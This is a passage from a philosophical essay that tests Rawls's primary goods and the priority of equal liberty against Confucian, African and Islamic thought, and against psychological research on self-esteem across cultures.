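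Other Confucians find more support for Rawls's economic concerns in the same classics. May Sim (2023) argues that Confucius's ethics of virtue can help people practise social justice. Joseph Chan, in *Making Sense of Confucian Justice*, starts from *gong*, or impartiality, which requires a ruler to care for everyone without favouritism. He infers that everyone should have enough material goods to live an ethically good life, that everyone should receive an education, and that public offices should go to those who merit them. Mencius held that a ruler who lets his people starve when he could feed them is as responsible as if he had killed them.

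Chinese governments put some of this into practice. In 1386 a Ming dynasty decree granted poor people over 80 a monthly allowance of rice, wine and meat. For centuries, competitive examinations were the main route to office. Universal education remained largely an ideal, although by one estimate private and charitable schools had taught basic literacy to between a third and a half of school-age boys by the late nineteenth century.

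But Chan finds no demand in the classics for equal life chances or equal wealth. Suppose 20,000 a year is enough for a family to live decently and look after its grandparents. If one family has 20,000 and another has 200,000, the poorer family has no complaint under this view. Rawls would ask whether a different workable scheme could raise the 20,000 to 25,000. Similarly, the examination hall must admit Hua, but no one has to make up for the tutors she never had.

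The dispute is therefore over fair equality of opportunity, not opportunity as such. Chan accepts much of what Rawls wants for the poor, but his reason is that people need it to live an ethical life. Since further wealth does little for that purpose, he has no principle that continues to favour the worst off once they have enough. *Ideas of justice and reconstructions of Confucian justice* (2016), which compares Chan, Sim and Fan, points out that all three draw on Western theories of justice as well as Chinese texts. Their disagreement is therefore not simply between China and the West.

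### Should every vote count the same?

Tongdong Bai (2020), in *Against Political Equality*, makes a narrower case than Fan. He wants to keep the rule of law and most liberal rights, but he opposes basing political legitimacy on equal votes alone. Rawls's ideal democracy has a majority of reasonable citizens, but Bai thinks no real democracy has a majority that is both reasonable and well informed. He proposes a hybrid regime in which everyone may vote for a popular branch of government, which shares power with people who have passed examinations or proved themselves in lower offices.

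Suppose Lin, a rice farmer, helps elect a chamber that abolishes a fund for village schools in order to cut taxes before the next election. A second chamber, whose members qualified by examination, restores the fund. Lin has less power than she would under a purely elected government, but her children get a school. Bai defends such arrangements with a "political difference principle", which permits political inequality if it benefits the materially worst off. Rawls accepts economic inequality on similar terms, so Bai asks why he should not accept political inequality too.

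Rawls puts liberty before income, so in his view Lin's school cannot make up for her smaller share of power. Bai points out that in *A Theory of Justice* Rawls did not dismiss plural voting, John Stuart Mill's proposal to give better-educated people extra votes. But Rawls required such a scheme to benefit the people with fewer votes by making their other liberties more secure, and a gain in income would not be enough.

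Similarly, Bai thinks populist politics in Europe and the United States has led to encroachments on liberty, and he wants to limit democracy to save liberalism. He presents the project in the same way when he replies to his critics in *A Moderate, A-metaphysical, and Hierarchical Proposal to Save Liberal Orders* (2022). If examined legislators protected an unpopular religion better than elected ones do, Rawls would have to take the proposal seriously. But an examination cannot guarantee that the people who pass it will care about liberty, and Lin would have fewer means of removing them if they did not.

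Some of Bai's other evidence does not support unequal votes. He suggests that Japan and South Korea may have more equal incomes than the United States because their business leaders can satisfy their ambition with social respect rather than money. He acknowledges that this explanation may be wrong, and even if it is right, both countries give every citizen one vote, so at most they show that deference to rank can coexist with equal votes. He also cites Mencius's remark that if rough shoes and fine shoes sold at the same price, nobody would make fine ones. This is a good argument for paying skilled shoemakers more, but it does not justify giving wise people extra votes, because people do not need that reward to become wise.

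Bai and Rawls disagree about what entitles a person to a share in government. Bai believes that everyone has the same potential to become morally and politically excellent, but that people have to earn the right to govern by developing it. Rawls requires only that they have the two moral powers to a minimum degree. Bai is nonetheless more egalitarian than the rulers of Kazanistan, because Elias, the Christian shopkeeper whom they bar from the highest offices, could sit Bai's examinations. So Bai accepts open access to offices but rejects the equal political liberties.

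Yvonne Chiu (2022), in *The Individualistic Roots of Virtue*, observes that Bai also rejects autonomy, which she describes as a foundational value of liberalism. He rejects it as a reason for rights but keeps most of the rights themselves. He adapts Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus so that a Confucian can support free speech, for example, without believing that individuals make their own moral law. He also allows people to accept liberal institutions as a second-best compromise, whereas Rawls wanted a sincere moral commitment. Daniel Corrigan argues that such departures from Rawls's method have significant consequences for Bai's theory of human rights.

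Sungmoon Kim, another political theorist in Hong Kong, defends equal votes from within a Confucian society. In *Public Reason Confucianism* (2016), he starts from the fact that South Koreans belong to many religions or none but still share habits such as respect for elders and concern for family harmony. He argues that a democratic state may promote such values if it respects constitutional rights and gives reasons that citizens of different faiths can accept. For example, a Korean Christian and a Korean atheist who have never read Mencius might both support a tax allowance for people who look after their parents.

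In *Democracy after Virtue* (2018), Kim argues against proposals for rule by the virtuous. He says that people who disagree deeply about how to live will also disagree about who is virtuous enough to rule, so they need a fair way to settle the question. Democracy is useful for this, and he thinks people who govern themselves democratically can come to value it for its own sake. His point about disagreement is a good reply to Bai, since someone has to decide what Bai's examinations test. Kim thus accepts equal political liberties, but he bases them on the needs of a divided society with Confucian habits rather than on a view of citizens as people without such ties.

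### Free speech for the sake of virtue

Joseph Chan, in *Moral Autonomy, Civil Liberties, and Confucianism* (2002), asks what the early Confucians could say for freedom of expression. They thought that a moral life requires moral motives, though they had no concept of a right to live as one chooses. Confucius said that if a ruler controls people by punishment, they will stay out of trouble but feel no shame. He despised the "honest villager", who behaves well only to please the neighbours. Chan infers that a state that enforces orthodoxy will mostly produce people like this.

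He adds that virtue takes judgment. Confucius accepted a change from linen to silk caps because silk was more frugal, but rejected the fashion of bowing only after climbing the steps because he thought it too casual. He had to think about the purpose of each ritual to know which changes to accept. People struggle to learn such judgment if nobody may question received wisdom or hear a false opinion refuted.

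This argument protects less speech than Rawls would. Suppose a popular novel persuades many young readers that they owe their parents nothing. The argument counts against arresting the readers, because arrest would not make them love their parents. But banning the novel would not force anyone to pretend to a virtue, nor would it stop a whole population from thinking. Chan concedes that the classical argument cannot rule out such a ban. Mencius wanted his followers to fight rival schools with words, but Xunzi said that a gentleman has to rely on persuasion only when he lacks the power to punish.

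The underlying difference is that Chan's early Confucians value a freedom according to what people do with it, while many liberals think a person's choice deserves respect even when it is a bad one. These Confucians can defend the freedom to study or care for a parent because these are good things to do. If someone wants to waste his life, they may leave him alone because force won't improve him, but they see no value in his being free to waste it.

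Chan therefore wants modern Confucians to add personal autonomy, the idea that people should direct their own lives. In a village where sons did the same work as their fathers, a father knew enough to choose a trade and a bride for his son. A father today may know nothing about his daughter's profession or the city where she works. If he loves her, Chan argues, he should help her choose well rather than choose for her. She no longer has to obey her parents in everything, but she can still honour and support them, and she can show respect by asking for their advice.

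This argument depends very little on democratic culture. Once young people began to find work that their parents did not understand, it would apply even in the kingdom of Ana, who thinks people's claims depend on their station. It also leaves autonomy as one value among several. Chan would let a state restrict a choice that is seriously wrong and has dire consequences, after weighing the harm against the value of letting people decide for themselves. He accepts most civil liberties for other reasons, but he doesn't give them the strict priority that Rawls does.

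Franz Mang (2017), in *Confucianism, Perfectionism, and Liberal Society*, proposes that a Confucian theory for a liberal society should make room for as many reasonable ways of life as possible while remaining recognisably Confucian. He thinks Chan's theory largely meets both conditions. Chiu (2017), in *Democracy without Autonomy*, is more doubtful about the role of autonomy in Chan's theory, and thinks this role does not always match Chan's own account.

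### Does a person have to earn personhood?

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti challenged the starting point of liberal theories in "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984). Western philosophers usually define a person by a feature of the individual, such as reason or memory. In the African thought Menkiti described, a human being becomes a person gradually, by taking part in the community and fulfilling duties there. A baby is not yet a person in this full sense, and an adult can fail to become one. Menkiti pointed out that a small child's burial is often brief and simple, while an elder's funeral is elaborate.

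Menkiti went further than Western communitarians who complain that liberals overlook people's attachments. He concluded that African societies put individuals' duties to the community before their rights. He thought Rawls came closer to the African view than most Western philosophers, because Rawls connects what we owe people with their capacity for a sense of justice. But Rawls requires only that people have this capacity, not that they have used it well.

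Suppose Adaeze grew up in a village whose families pooled their money to train her as a nurse. She is now the only nurse there, and a hospital in Lagos offers her three times her salary. Rawls's primary goods include free movement and free choice of occupation, so the village may not keep her against her will, although it could hold her to a fair contract she had signed. If her duties to the village come first, she should stay while it needs her, and the elders may feel entitled to insist.

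Menkiti's account of degrees of personhood does not by itself settle how much liberty people should have. Even if Adaeze becomes a fuller person by staying, it doesn't follow that someone may force her to stay, just as a person can have a duty to be grateful that no court should enforce. Nor does it follow that elders should have more legal rights because they have achieved more. Menkiti ranks individual rights below communal duties but does not say which rights a government may take away.

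The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye rejected the extreme version of this view in "Person and Community in African Thought" (1992). He drew on the thought of the Akan, a people of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. When Akan speakers say that someone "is not a person", he explained, they are criticising that person's conduct, not denying that he or she is human. An Akan proverb compares a clan to trees that look like a single mass from a distance but stand separately up close. People depend on their community, Gyekye argued, but they can also reason, choose, and criticise the practices they grew up with.

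Gyekye called his position moderate communitarianism. He argued that individuals have rights because they have dignity and capacities of their own, and that a community benefits when its members can use their talents. But he did not want people to insist on their rights regardless of the effect on others, and he expected a communitarian society to set some rights aside for more important common goals. On this view, Adaeze would have a right to go to Lagos, but also a strong duty to consider the village before using it. Gyekye kept most of Rawls's liberties but rejected their fixed priority. He gave no precise rule for when the village's need in an emergency, such as an epidemic, would outweigh Adaeze's right.

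### One Igbo reading of Rawls

Paul Nnodim (2020), in *Beyond Justice as Fairness*, applies a similar argument directly to Rawls. He thinks *The Law of Peoples* oversimplifies people outside the West by treating them mainly as members of groups. He tests Rawls's view against the ideas of the Igbo of southeastern Nigeria, and says other African peoples may think differently.

In the Igbo view that Nnodim describes, personhood has two dimensions. The first belongs to every human being, who consists of a body, a spirit and a *chi*, a personal share of God's creative essence that also guides the person's destiny. No two people have the same *chi*. According to a proverb, when someone says yes, their *chi* says yes too, so people are responsible for what they make of their lives. The second dimension is moral standing, which people acquire through life with others and can lose by behaving badly.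 A child who has not yet acquired that standing is already a person in the first sense.

This distinction answers the most worrying reading of Menkiti. If Adaeze leaves for Lagos, her neighbours may think less of her, but she keeps the worth she was born with. Nnodim concludes that an Igbo person can make claims that do not come from the group, and that Igbo thought can therefore support most articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

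He also offers a historical explanation for the usual contrast between individualist Europe and communal Africa. During the struggle against colonial rule in the 1950s and 1960s, African intellectuals stressed the communal self to reject an identity that Europeans had imposed on them. He thinks this was useful then but does harm now, because people who want to delay human rights in Africa can say that Africans think as groups. His explanation is a reason not to treat any statement about "the African person", including Menkiti's, as a neutral description.

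Nnodim borrows a method from the Sudanese-American legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, who calls it the search for retrospective cultural legitimacy. People take a human right already in international law and, in open discussion with people from other cultures, look for reasons in their own traditions to support it. They can then accept the right for their own reasons even if it came from elsewhere. Nnodim thinks Rawls should have let nonliberal peoples try this with the full Universal Declaration before he shortened the list of rights on their behalf.

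The method works better for some goods than for others. Belief in a unique *chi* is a good reason not to enslave or silence anyone, but it is not obviously a reason to give everyone an equal vote. The novelist Chinua Achebe speculated that this belief might explain the fierce egalitarianism of Igbo politics. Nnodim doubts this in a note, because precolonial Igbo society had no kings or queens but was still hierarchical, with a council of male elders and titled men. An Igbo woman who wanted a seat on that council could appeal to her *chi*, but she would have to argue that the elders had misunderstood what having a *chi* implied.

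### Government without winners and losers

Kwasi Wiredu, also from Ghana, drew a stronger political claim from African practice. In "Democracy and Consensus in African Traditional Politics" (1995), he described how each lineage of the Ashanti, an Akan people, chose a head to sit on a council with the chief. The council talked until it reached a consensus, which meant that any members who still disagreed were willing to let the decision go ahead.

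Wiredu argued that majority rule lets a minority have representatives but leaves its will out of decisions. Suppose 60 families want a new well at the north end of a village and 40 want it at the south end. If they vote, the well goes to the north end and the southern families get nothing. If they need consensus, the northern families have to offer something, perhaps a pipe to the south or a promise that the next well will go there. Wiredu worried most about African states where parties follow ethnic lines, because the same group can lose every election.

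Wiredu accepts political participation but rejects government by whichever party wins a majority. He wanted a system in which people could form political associations and elect representatives, and he did not defend one-party rule, which he thought silenced the losers altogether. In one respect he asks for more than Rawls does, because he thinks every citizen has a right to some influence on the outcome. A Rawlsian citizen has an equal vote but may still lose every time. Wiredu also asks for much more than Kazanistan gives, since its officials must answer Elias's objection to Friday closing but can then close his shop anyway.

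The proposal's weakness is that some conflicts have no middle ground. Wiredu believed that people's deepest interests ultimately coincide, even when they do not see it. The Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze questioned this in a 1997 reply. The deepest interests of a landlord and his tenants, for example, may well conflict. Requiring consensus can also pressure a lone dissenter to give in, or let the better-off block any change. An equal vote with secure rights protects the dissenter better but does less for a group that is always outvoted.

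### Virtue and obedience in Cairo

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied the women's mosque movement in Cairo in the 1990s. Herr later used this movement to defend Rawls's picture of group members, but Mahmood used it in *Politics of Piety* (2005) to question the assumption, common among liberals and feminists, that people naturally want to be free of their society's norms and that women show agency only when they resist those norms.

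One woman in her study was outspoken by nature but believed that God required modesty. At first she thought it would be hypocritical to act shy when she did not feel shy. After reading a passage of the Quran, she decided to act shy until the behaviour shaped her feelings. She was using her conduct to change what she wanted, much as a pianist practises scales to become a musician. A liberal observer might overlook this by asking whether her conduct expressed what she really wanted.

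This is a serious difficulty for a defence of liberty that relies on people's interest in stepping back from their way of life and revising it. The woman was reflective and determined, but she wanted modesty to become second nature to her and did not treat it as one option among many. More choices might not have helped her, and constant encouragement to question her aim could have made it harder to reach.

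Yet the movement's members needed several of the liberties on Rawls's list. They had to leave home, meet, teach and discuss religious texts, in a country whose government monitored what people taught in mosques. Mahmood describes a woman who continued her religious training although her husband opposed it. She claimed this freedom by arguing, from the tradition's own ranking of duties, that her duty to God came before her duty to obey him.

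Mahmood's evidence therefore counts against one justification for liberty of conscience more than against the liberty itself. Rawls's argument against gambling with people's convictions applies well to these women. Mahmood did not ask what the law should guarantee to a woman who rejects the movement's idea of virtue. Such a woman needs the same liberty for the opposite purpose, and no one gains a right to make her submit just because others value submission.

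### Islamic reasons for liberal citizenship

Andrew March, an American political theorist, asked in *Islam and Liberal Citizenship* (2009) whether devout Muslims living as a minority in a liberal democracy can accept its terms for Islamic reasons. He looked for the answer in the works of Sunni jurists, because a believer who takes traditional law seriously is a harder test for Rawls than one who is already a liberal. The jurists disagree about whether Muslims may live under non-Muslim rule, but many permit it if they can practise their religion openly.

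On loyalty, the medieval jurist Ibn Qudama held that a Muslim who enters a non-Muslim country under a guarantee of safety may not betray its people, because they gave the guarantee on that understanding. Modern scholars can treat a visa or citizenship as a similar agreement. March also asks whether Muslims can go beyond keeping their word and care about their neighbours' welfare. He finds support in a verse of the Quran that allows kindness and justice towards people who have not fought Muslims over religion or driven them from their homes.

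A Muslim in Chicago could accept equal liberty of conscience on these grounds without thinking of her faith as something she might revise. Rawls hoped for this kind of acceptance from an overlapping consensus. But an argument about keeping one's agreements explains only why members of a minority should respect the liberties of others in a state that protects them. It does not show that the Muslim majority in Kazanistan should open the highest offices to Elias, because there he is the one living under terms set by others.

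Mohammad Fadel, a legal scholar in Toronto, argues more broadly in "The True, the Good and the Reasonable" (2008) that orthodox Muslims have their own grounds for a politics in which citizens justify laws with reasons that others can share. He notes that many medieval theologians taught that each person must reason their way to knowledge of God, not merely copy others. Jurists also accepted that qualified scholars would disagree about God's law and that no school could claim certainty on every question.

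These grounds apply whether Muslims are a majority or a minority. If people have a duty to inquire, a state that dictates the answer makes the duty harder to fulfil. The difficult case is someone who inquires and decides that Islam is false. Classical jurists generally prescribed death for a man who left Islam, and a Muslim who accepts Fadel's reasoning has to explain why that rule should no longer apply. Equal rights for women and non-Muslims require a similar argument, because the classical texts often give them a lesser legal status. March and Fadel both accept much of Rawls's list for Islamic reasons, but they do not show that most Muslims already reason as they do.

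Hossein Houshmand (2024), in *Gerechtigkeit als Grundlage des Weltfriedens* ("Justice as the Foundation of Global Peace"), defends a Muslim society without equal citizenship. He argues that a decent society must protect people's basic agency, meaning their ability to act on their own will and affirm their own values, but need not encourage them to question what it expects of them. He thinks this protection is enough for genuine cooperation if rulers also consult their people.

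Martha Nussbaum called Rawls's remedies for women in such societies "inadequate and half-hearted". Houshmand finds this unfair, because a decent society has to give all its members, including women, some political representation. Nussbaum could accept this and still object that some representation is not an equal share. Houshmand ranks equal political rights below a people's right to reach them in its own time, though he does not reject them as bad.

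His argument also rests far more on Rawls than on Islamic law or what Muslims say they want. He reports that other scholars have suggested Oman, Kuwait, Malaysia and even Saudi Arabia as possible examples of decent societies. Saudi Arabia is hard to reconcile with Rawls's tests because it has long forbidden churches and public worship by non-Muslims, whereas Elias could at least go to church in Kazanistan.

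Houshmand offers a more promising comparison with eighteenth-century Britain, which had a constitutional government and limited representation long before it became a democracy. He uses it to show that hierarchical societies can reform gradually. The comparison also shows that people in such a society can want equal rights before its institutions recognise them. Catholics could not sit in the British Parliament until 1829, and those who campaigned for admission did so before Britain was a democracy.

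## Does self-respect depend on equal citizenship everywhere?

Self-respect does not depend on equal citizenship everywhere. People also get it from a craft, a faith, a family or a role, even in societies that deny them equal citizenship. Rawls's argument that self-respect requires equal liberties is strongest where people already base their standing on citizenship. But almost everywhere, equal citizenship has the advantage that people keep it when they fall ill, fail at their work or offend their neighbours.

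Before 1829 the Duke of Norfolk, a Catholic, had great estates and the deference of his tenants but could not take his seat in the House of Lords. Rawls would say that the law publicly marked him as an inferior, whatever his tenants thought of him. A Catholic ploughman on one of those estates could not vote before or after 1829, and he may have cared much more about the opinion of his priest and neighbours than about the vote.

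### What Rawls means by self-respect

Rawls calls self-respect perhaps the most important primary good. In *A Theory of Justice*, he divides it into two parts: a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, and confidence in one's ability to carry it out. A student nurse may be sure that nursing matters but doubt that she will ever be good at it, while a skilled accountant may think his job pointless. Rawls thinks that people without self-respect sink into apathy, and then the other primary goods are of little use to them. For example, being free to choose an occupation does not help someone who thinks none is worth having.

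Rawls believes that people's conviction of their own worth needs two kinds of support. They need a plan of life that uses the abilities they have trained, because they enjoy using them and will find a plan that never does so dull. They also need appreciation from people they esteem in turn, which doesn't require great achievements. Members of a village choir may sing badly by professional standards and still get all the appreciation they need from one another. Rawls thinks it is normally enough to belong to one such group, provided that citizens also respect one another's aims in public life.

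The primary good is the social bases of self-respect, rather than self-respect itself, because a government cannot distribute a feeling. It can give everyone a vote and a fair trial, but a man who has both may still despise himself after a divorce, and a slaveholder may think highly of himself. Measuring justice by these feelings would imply that the state owes the divorced man something and that nothing is wrong with the slaveholder's position. Rawls was not consistent about this in 1971, when he often called self-respect itself the primary good. He also allowed that a society might have to count the self-respect poorer people lose when they see how much others have, though he called this an unwelcome complication and hoped that just institutions would make it unnecessary.

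Rawls also used the word "self-respect" for several attitudes. *Self-Respect and Justice* separates recognising that one is a person from judging how good a person one is, and criticises Rawls for not doing so. For example, a soldier may be ashamed of his cowardice and still insist that his officers have no right to beat him. The Japanese scholar Kurimura (栗村), in *ジョン・ロールズの「自尊の社会的基盤」の検討* ("An Examination of John Rawls's 'Social Bases of Self-Respect'"), finds four levels of self-respect in Rawls. Kurimura partly defends him for not separating them, arguing that their social bases work together when citizens stand as equals and respect one another's ways of life. This is a good account of the society Rawls had in mind, but it leaves open what happens where people do not stand as equals.

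### Why Rawls ties self-respect to equal liberties

Rawls assumes that people care about how others rank them. If rank depends on income, one person can rise only if another falls. But everyone can have the same liberties, such as an equal vote and equal protection in court. Rawls therefore wants people's public status to come from equal citizenship, so that differences in income matter less to how they see themselves.

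Rawls adds that people in such a society would not accept a lesser liberty, because it would weaken their political position and publicly mark them as inferior, which he thinks would be humiliating.

Incomes remain unequal, but Rawls expects people to compare themselves mainly with others in a similar position. Thomas compares his pay with other drivers' pay, not a surgeon's. Rawls calls these "noncomparing groups", and he admits that a feudal or caste society can also have them. Its members compare themselves only with others of their own rank, and their religion may teach that every station is equally noble. Rawls objects to relying on false beliefs about a fixed order, but this objection does not apply to Ana's support for her king.

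Why should separate groups make unequal incomes bearable but not unequal rights? Rawls's best answer is that citizens meet in public affairs. Thomas may never see the surgeon's house, but if the surgeon could vote and Thomas could not, Thomas would be reminded of that inequality at every election.

This answer depends on a democratic culture, because a lesser political status humiliates people who think they are entitled to an equal one. Rawls builds that expectation into his account, since the members of his well-ordered society believe they have a right to equal respect in settling their society's principles. His conclusion is also conditional: the priority of equal liberties becomes all the more necessary when equal citizenship is what meets the need for status. Ana thinks governing is the king's duty and not hers, so having no vote on taxes may insult her no more than having no vote on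 how a surgeon operates insults a patient.

Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, reads Rawls as also assuming that basic liberties support self-respect because a society that gives them priority values the pursuit of individual goals as such, and so encourages its citizens' hopes of autonomous self-realisation. The woman in Cairo who trained herself to be modest thought her goal worthwhile for a different reason, that God required it. She needed the state to leave her free to pursue it, but not to value individual goals in general.

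### Respect from roles, honour, piety and family

In many societies people earn respect by doing what their position requires. A midwife in Ana's kingdom cannot vote, but she has a difficult skill, knows that it matters and sees that her neighbours know it too. She meets both of Rawls's conditions for a sense of worth, perhaps better than a voter who finds his job pointless.

These sources of respect differ in how secure they are. A believer in prison can still think she has pleased God, even though she has lost most of her liberties. Honour in the sense of reputation is much more fragile because it depends on what other people say. Where a family's honour depends on its daughters' conduct, a father may protect his own self-respect by restricting what they do. Family rank is secure for those born into it but offers nothing to people born into low-ranking families.

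Equal worth does not have to come from citizenship either. In Nnodim's account of Igbo thought, everyone has it from birth and keeps it after a bad harvest or a lost quarrel.

Rawls can welcome most of this, because he expects people to get much of their self-respect from churches, trades and families, all of which equal liberties protect. The midwife would keep the respect she gets from her work if she gained the vote. But equal citizenship does threaten self-respect that depends on ranking above others. A landlord whose tenants have always had to dismount when he rode past will lose something he values when the law treats them as his equals. Rawls would not count this loss as a reason against equality, and he is right not to, since the landlord's satisfaction depended on his tenants being treated as inferiors. Still, equal citizenship can lower some people's self-respect while raising other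 people's.

### The self-respect of peoples

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls describes a people's proper respect for itself, which does not come from individual rights. He calls it *amour-propre*, borrowing Rousseau's term, and says it rests on a shared awareness of the people's past trials and its culture's achievements. This respect is separate from a people's interest in security, so Rawls's imaginary country of Kazanistan could be safe from attack and still resent being excluded from a conference as backward.

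A people with this self-respect insists that other peoples recognise it as an equal, and a just people recognises them as equals in return. Peoples may still agree to some inequalities in the organisations they share, just as citizens accept some differences in pay.

Rawls opposed treating decent peoples as inferior partly because it may wound their individual members too. A woman with no share in governing her country might still feel insulted if a foreign minister called it primitive. So Rawls accepts that part of a person's self-respect can come from belonging to a respected people. *Life satisfaction effects of national identity, global identity, and their interactions* offers some indirect evidence for this. It analyses about 100,000 responses and finds that people who are prouder of their nation tend to be more satisfied with their lives. The coefficient for national pride was 0.22,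 about three times the coefficient for seeing oneself as a citizen of the world. However, national pride is not the same as respect from foreigners, and being satisfied with life may make people more likely to feel proud.

The account raises a problem for Rawls, who thinks that unequal standing wounds a people but allows a decent society to give its own members unequal standing. He can reply that peoples see themselves as free and equal, while members of a hierarchy need not. That may be true of Ana but not of Elias, the Christian shopkeeper in Kazanistan, who can think himself the equal of his Muslim neighbours whatever the constitution provides. His exclusion from the highest offices could then hurt him in much the way that exclusion from the conference would hurt Kazanistan. Kazanistan's rulers would make the same complaint if they were excluded from the conference, so they can hardly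 say that they don't understand his.

### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists have studied self-esteem, which is close to self-respect. Most measure it with the Rosenberg scale, a questionnaire with ten statements about oneself, and many long assumed that everyone needs the kind of positive self-view it measures. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (1999) challenged this assumption in *Is There a Universal Need for Positive Self-Regard?* by comparing research from Japan with research from the United States and Canada.

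Fewer than 7 per cent of Canadians of European descent scored below the midpoint of the self-esteem scale, while the scores of Japanese people who had never lived abroad were spread fairly evenly around a point near the midpoint. Over 4,000 Canadian and Japanese students were then sorted into seven groups by their exposure to North American culture, from Japanese who had never left Japan to Canadians of European descent. Self-esteem rose with exposure, and third-generation Asian Canadians scored the same as European Canadians.

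People who move abroad may differ from those who stay at home, so studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. One group of Japanese exchange students gained 1.8 points on average during seven months in Canada, and Canadians who went to Japan to teach English lost 1.0 point over the same length of time. But another group of Japanese students, first tested before leaving home, gained only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Within that group, those who took most to Canadian life tended to gain more.

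Heine and colleagues conclude that the need for positive self-regard, as psychologists usually understand it, is not universal. They argue that Japanese people show they belong by noticing where they fall short of shared standards and working to improve. The closest Japanese words for self-confidence and self-respect can suggest conceit, and discussions of the subject often use the borrowed English term *serufu esutiimu*.

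The psychologist Constantine Sedikides and his colleagues disagreed, arguing in 2003 that people in both cultures see themselves as better than others on the traits their own culture values. Americans rated themselves above a typical group member on traits such as independence, and Japanese participants did so on traits such as loyalty to the group. The researchers later pooled the results of many studies and reached the same conclusion.

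*Which studies test whether self-enhancement is pancultural?* (2007), a reply from Heine's side, objects that this conclusion rests on one method, asking people to compare themselves with an average person. Other methods gave conflicting results, and an analysis of all the studies found no support for a universal tendency to see oneself too favourably. The objection is serious because people tend to rate almost any individual above a vague average, so the method may exaggerate how highly they think of themselves.

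A generally favourable view of oneself seems to be very widespread, though this does not show that people everywhere exaggerate their merits. Schmitt and Allik (2005) gave the Rosenberg self-esteem scale to 16,998 people in 53 nations, in 28 languages, and the average score was above the midpoint in every nation. People in more collectivist cultures were more likely to choose neutral answers, so part of the difference in scores between countries may reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

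Recent studies have also linked self-esteem to life satisfaction and happiness outside the West. Alabdulaziz (2025), in *More than a Feeling*, found that Saudi adolescents who were dissatisfied with their lives were over seven times more likely to report low self-esteem. *Cross-cultural study of religiosity, gratitude, and happiness* reports that religious adults in Malaysia and Indonesia tended to be happier, partly because they had higher self-esteem. Among Indonesians, religiosity also had a modest direct link with happiness, and the study suggests that self-esteem may matter somewhat less in very religious settings, where faith and community also sustain people. Neither result establishes causation, since unhappiness can lower self-esteem as well as result from low self-esteem. Still, both suggest that self-esteem is not a concern only of North Americans.

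### How far this bears on Rawls

Japan and Canada both give every adult citizen one vote, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of equal citizenship. If Japanese people score lower, something else must explain it. In the Saudi study, none of the adolescents lives in a democracy, so the differences between them cannot show what democracy would add.

The questionnaires also measure something different from Rawls's concept. A violinist in Osaka who finds fault with every performance she gives may score low on self-esteem, yet practise for six hours a day because she is convinced that playing well is worth a lifetime's effort. That conviction gives her the first part of Rawls's self-respect in full. Rawls never claimed that self-respect requires people to think themselves better than average, and he hoped for a society in which it would not depend on outdoing others.

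Some self-esteem research comes closer to what Rawls means by self-respect. Schmitt and Allik distinguish liking oneself from feeling competent, which roughly matches his two parts, and found that scores on both varied with how individualistic a culture was. One of the ten statements on Rosenberg's self-esteem scale is about feeling that one has worth on an equal plane with others. But someone can agree with it because she thinks God loves everyone equally, without believing that everyone should have an equal vote.

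*Age and gender differences in self-esteem (2016)*, which used answers from 985,937 people in 48 nations, found that men generally had higher self-esteem than women and that the gap tended to be larger in richer and more egalitarian countries. If equal status reliably raised self-esteem, we might expect the gap to be smaller where the sexes are treated more equally. Rawls's idea of noncomparing groups offers one possible explanation. Where men and women lead separate lives, a woman may compare herself mostly with other women, and equality gives her a reason to compare herself with men as well. Her self-esteem could then fall although her position had improved, which is a good reason for Rawls to judge institutions by the social bases of self-respect and not by how much self-respect people feel.

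Defining self-respect as something that only equals can have would avoid the evidence, but it could not prove to Ana that she needs equal citizenship. *The Moral Psychological Justification of Anger* comes close to this definition when it draws a useful distinction, tracing self-respect to mutual acknowledgment among equals and self-esteem to appraisal by others. Ana could accept the definition and say that what she has, and values, is something else.

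Researchers could better test Rawls's claim by following a group before and after it gains equal rights and comparing it with a similar group that does not. They would have to ask people what they think they are entitled to claim from others, as well as how good they feel about themselves.

### A person honoured in an inferior role

Suppose Ana's uncle Pavel is steward to a noble family, as his father was. He keeps the accounts, trains the grooms and settles quarrels between tenants. Villagers stand up when he comes in, and the lord rarely decides anything without asking him. But the law bars anyone of Pavel's birth from owning land or sitting on the district council, and he has to call the lord's ten-year-old son "sir". Pavel is proud of his work and would not change places with anyone.

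Pavel has both parts of self-respect as Rawls defines it. He thinks his life is worth living as he lives it, he knows that he is good at it, and people he respects agree. Yet Rawls also says that a publicly inferior rank is destructive of self-esteem. Pavel seems to be a counterexample unless he has merely learned to want what he can get, and his contentment alone doesn't show that he has.

If the lord struck Pavel for a mistake in the accounts, Pavel might resent it because he thinks no one may treat a man that way. He would then be respecting himself as a person, and not only as a steward. But he might think instead that a lord may do as he likes with his servants. He would then take pride in his service without believing that anyone owes him anything, and no amount of honour from the villagers would make up for that.

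Even if Pavel does respect himself as a person, his honour depends on things he cannot control. He may lose his sight at sixty, or a new lord may dismiss him. His son may be bad with figures and hate the work. The groom who mucks out the stables has the same low birth, and nobody stands up for him. Equal citizens can lose their jobs and reputations too, but they keep their standing in law. Ana could see why that matters without becoming a democrat.

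However, this argument supports a status that nobody can lose, not necessarily an equal one. The king could guarantee every subject a pension, a fair trial and protection from blows, and still keep people of Pavel's birth off the council. Whether the ban insults them depends partly on the reason for it. If the council needed members who understood land and money, Pavel could accept the decision to leave out a man who understood neither. But he has managed both for thirty years, so the only reason left is his birth. In a kingdom that honours him for serving well, it will be hard to explain why his birth should count for more than his service.

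## Do people outside liberal democracies want these goods?

Most people outside liberal democracies seem to want most of these goods. Majorities in many authoritarian countries say they want elections and free media. But many people would give up free speech for safety, and citizens of liberal democracies are about as willing to do so. The evidence is therefore much stronger for Rawls's claim that primary goods are widely useful than for his claim that liberty comes first.

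Nearly three-quarters of the world's people now live under autocratic rule, according to SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* (2026). If only citizens of democracies wanted the goods on Rawls's list, the list would suit only about a quarter of humanity.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a pollster finds that 70 per cent of people in a kingdom outside the liberal democratic world want free speech. Rawls originally made a stronger claim, that people want primary goods whatever else they want. A preacher may want free speech to win converts and a trader may want it to complain about taxes, while a farmer with no message and no complaint has little use for it. To support Rawls, the pollster would have to find that support for free speech is high across groups with very different aims.

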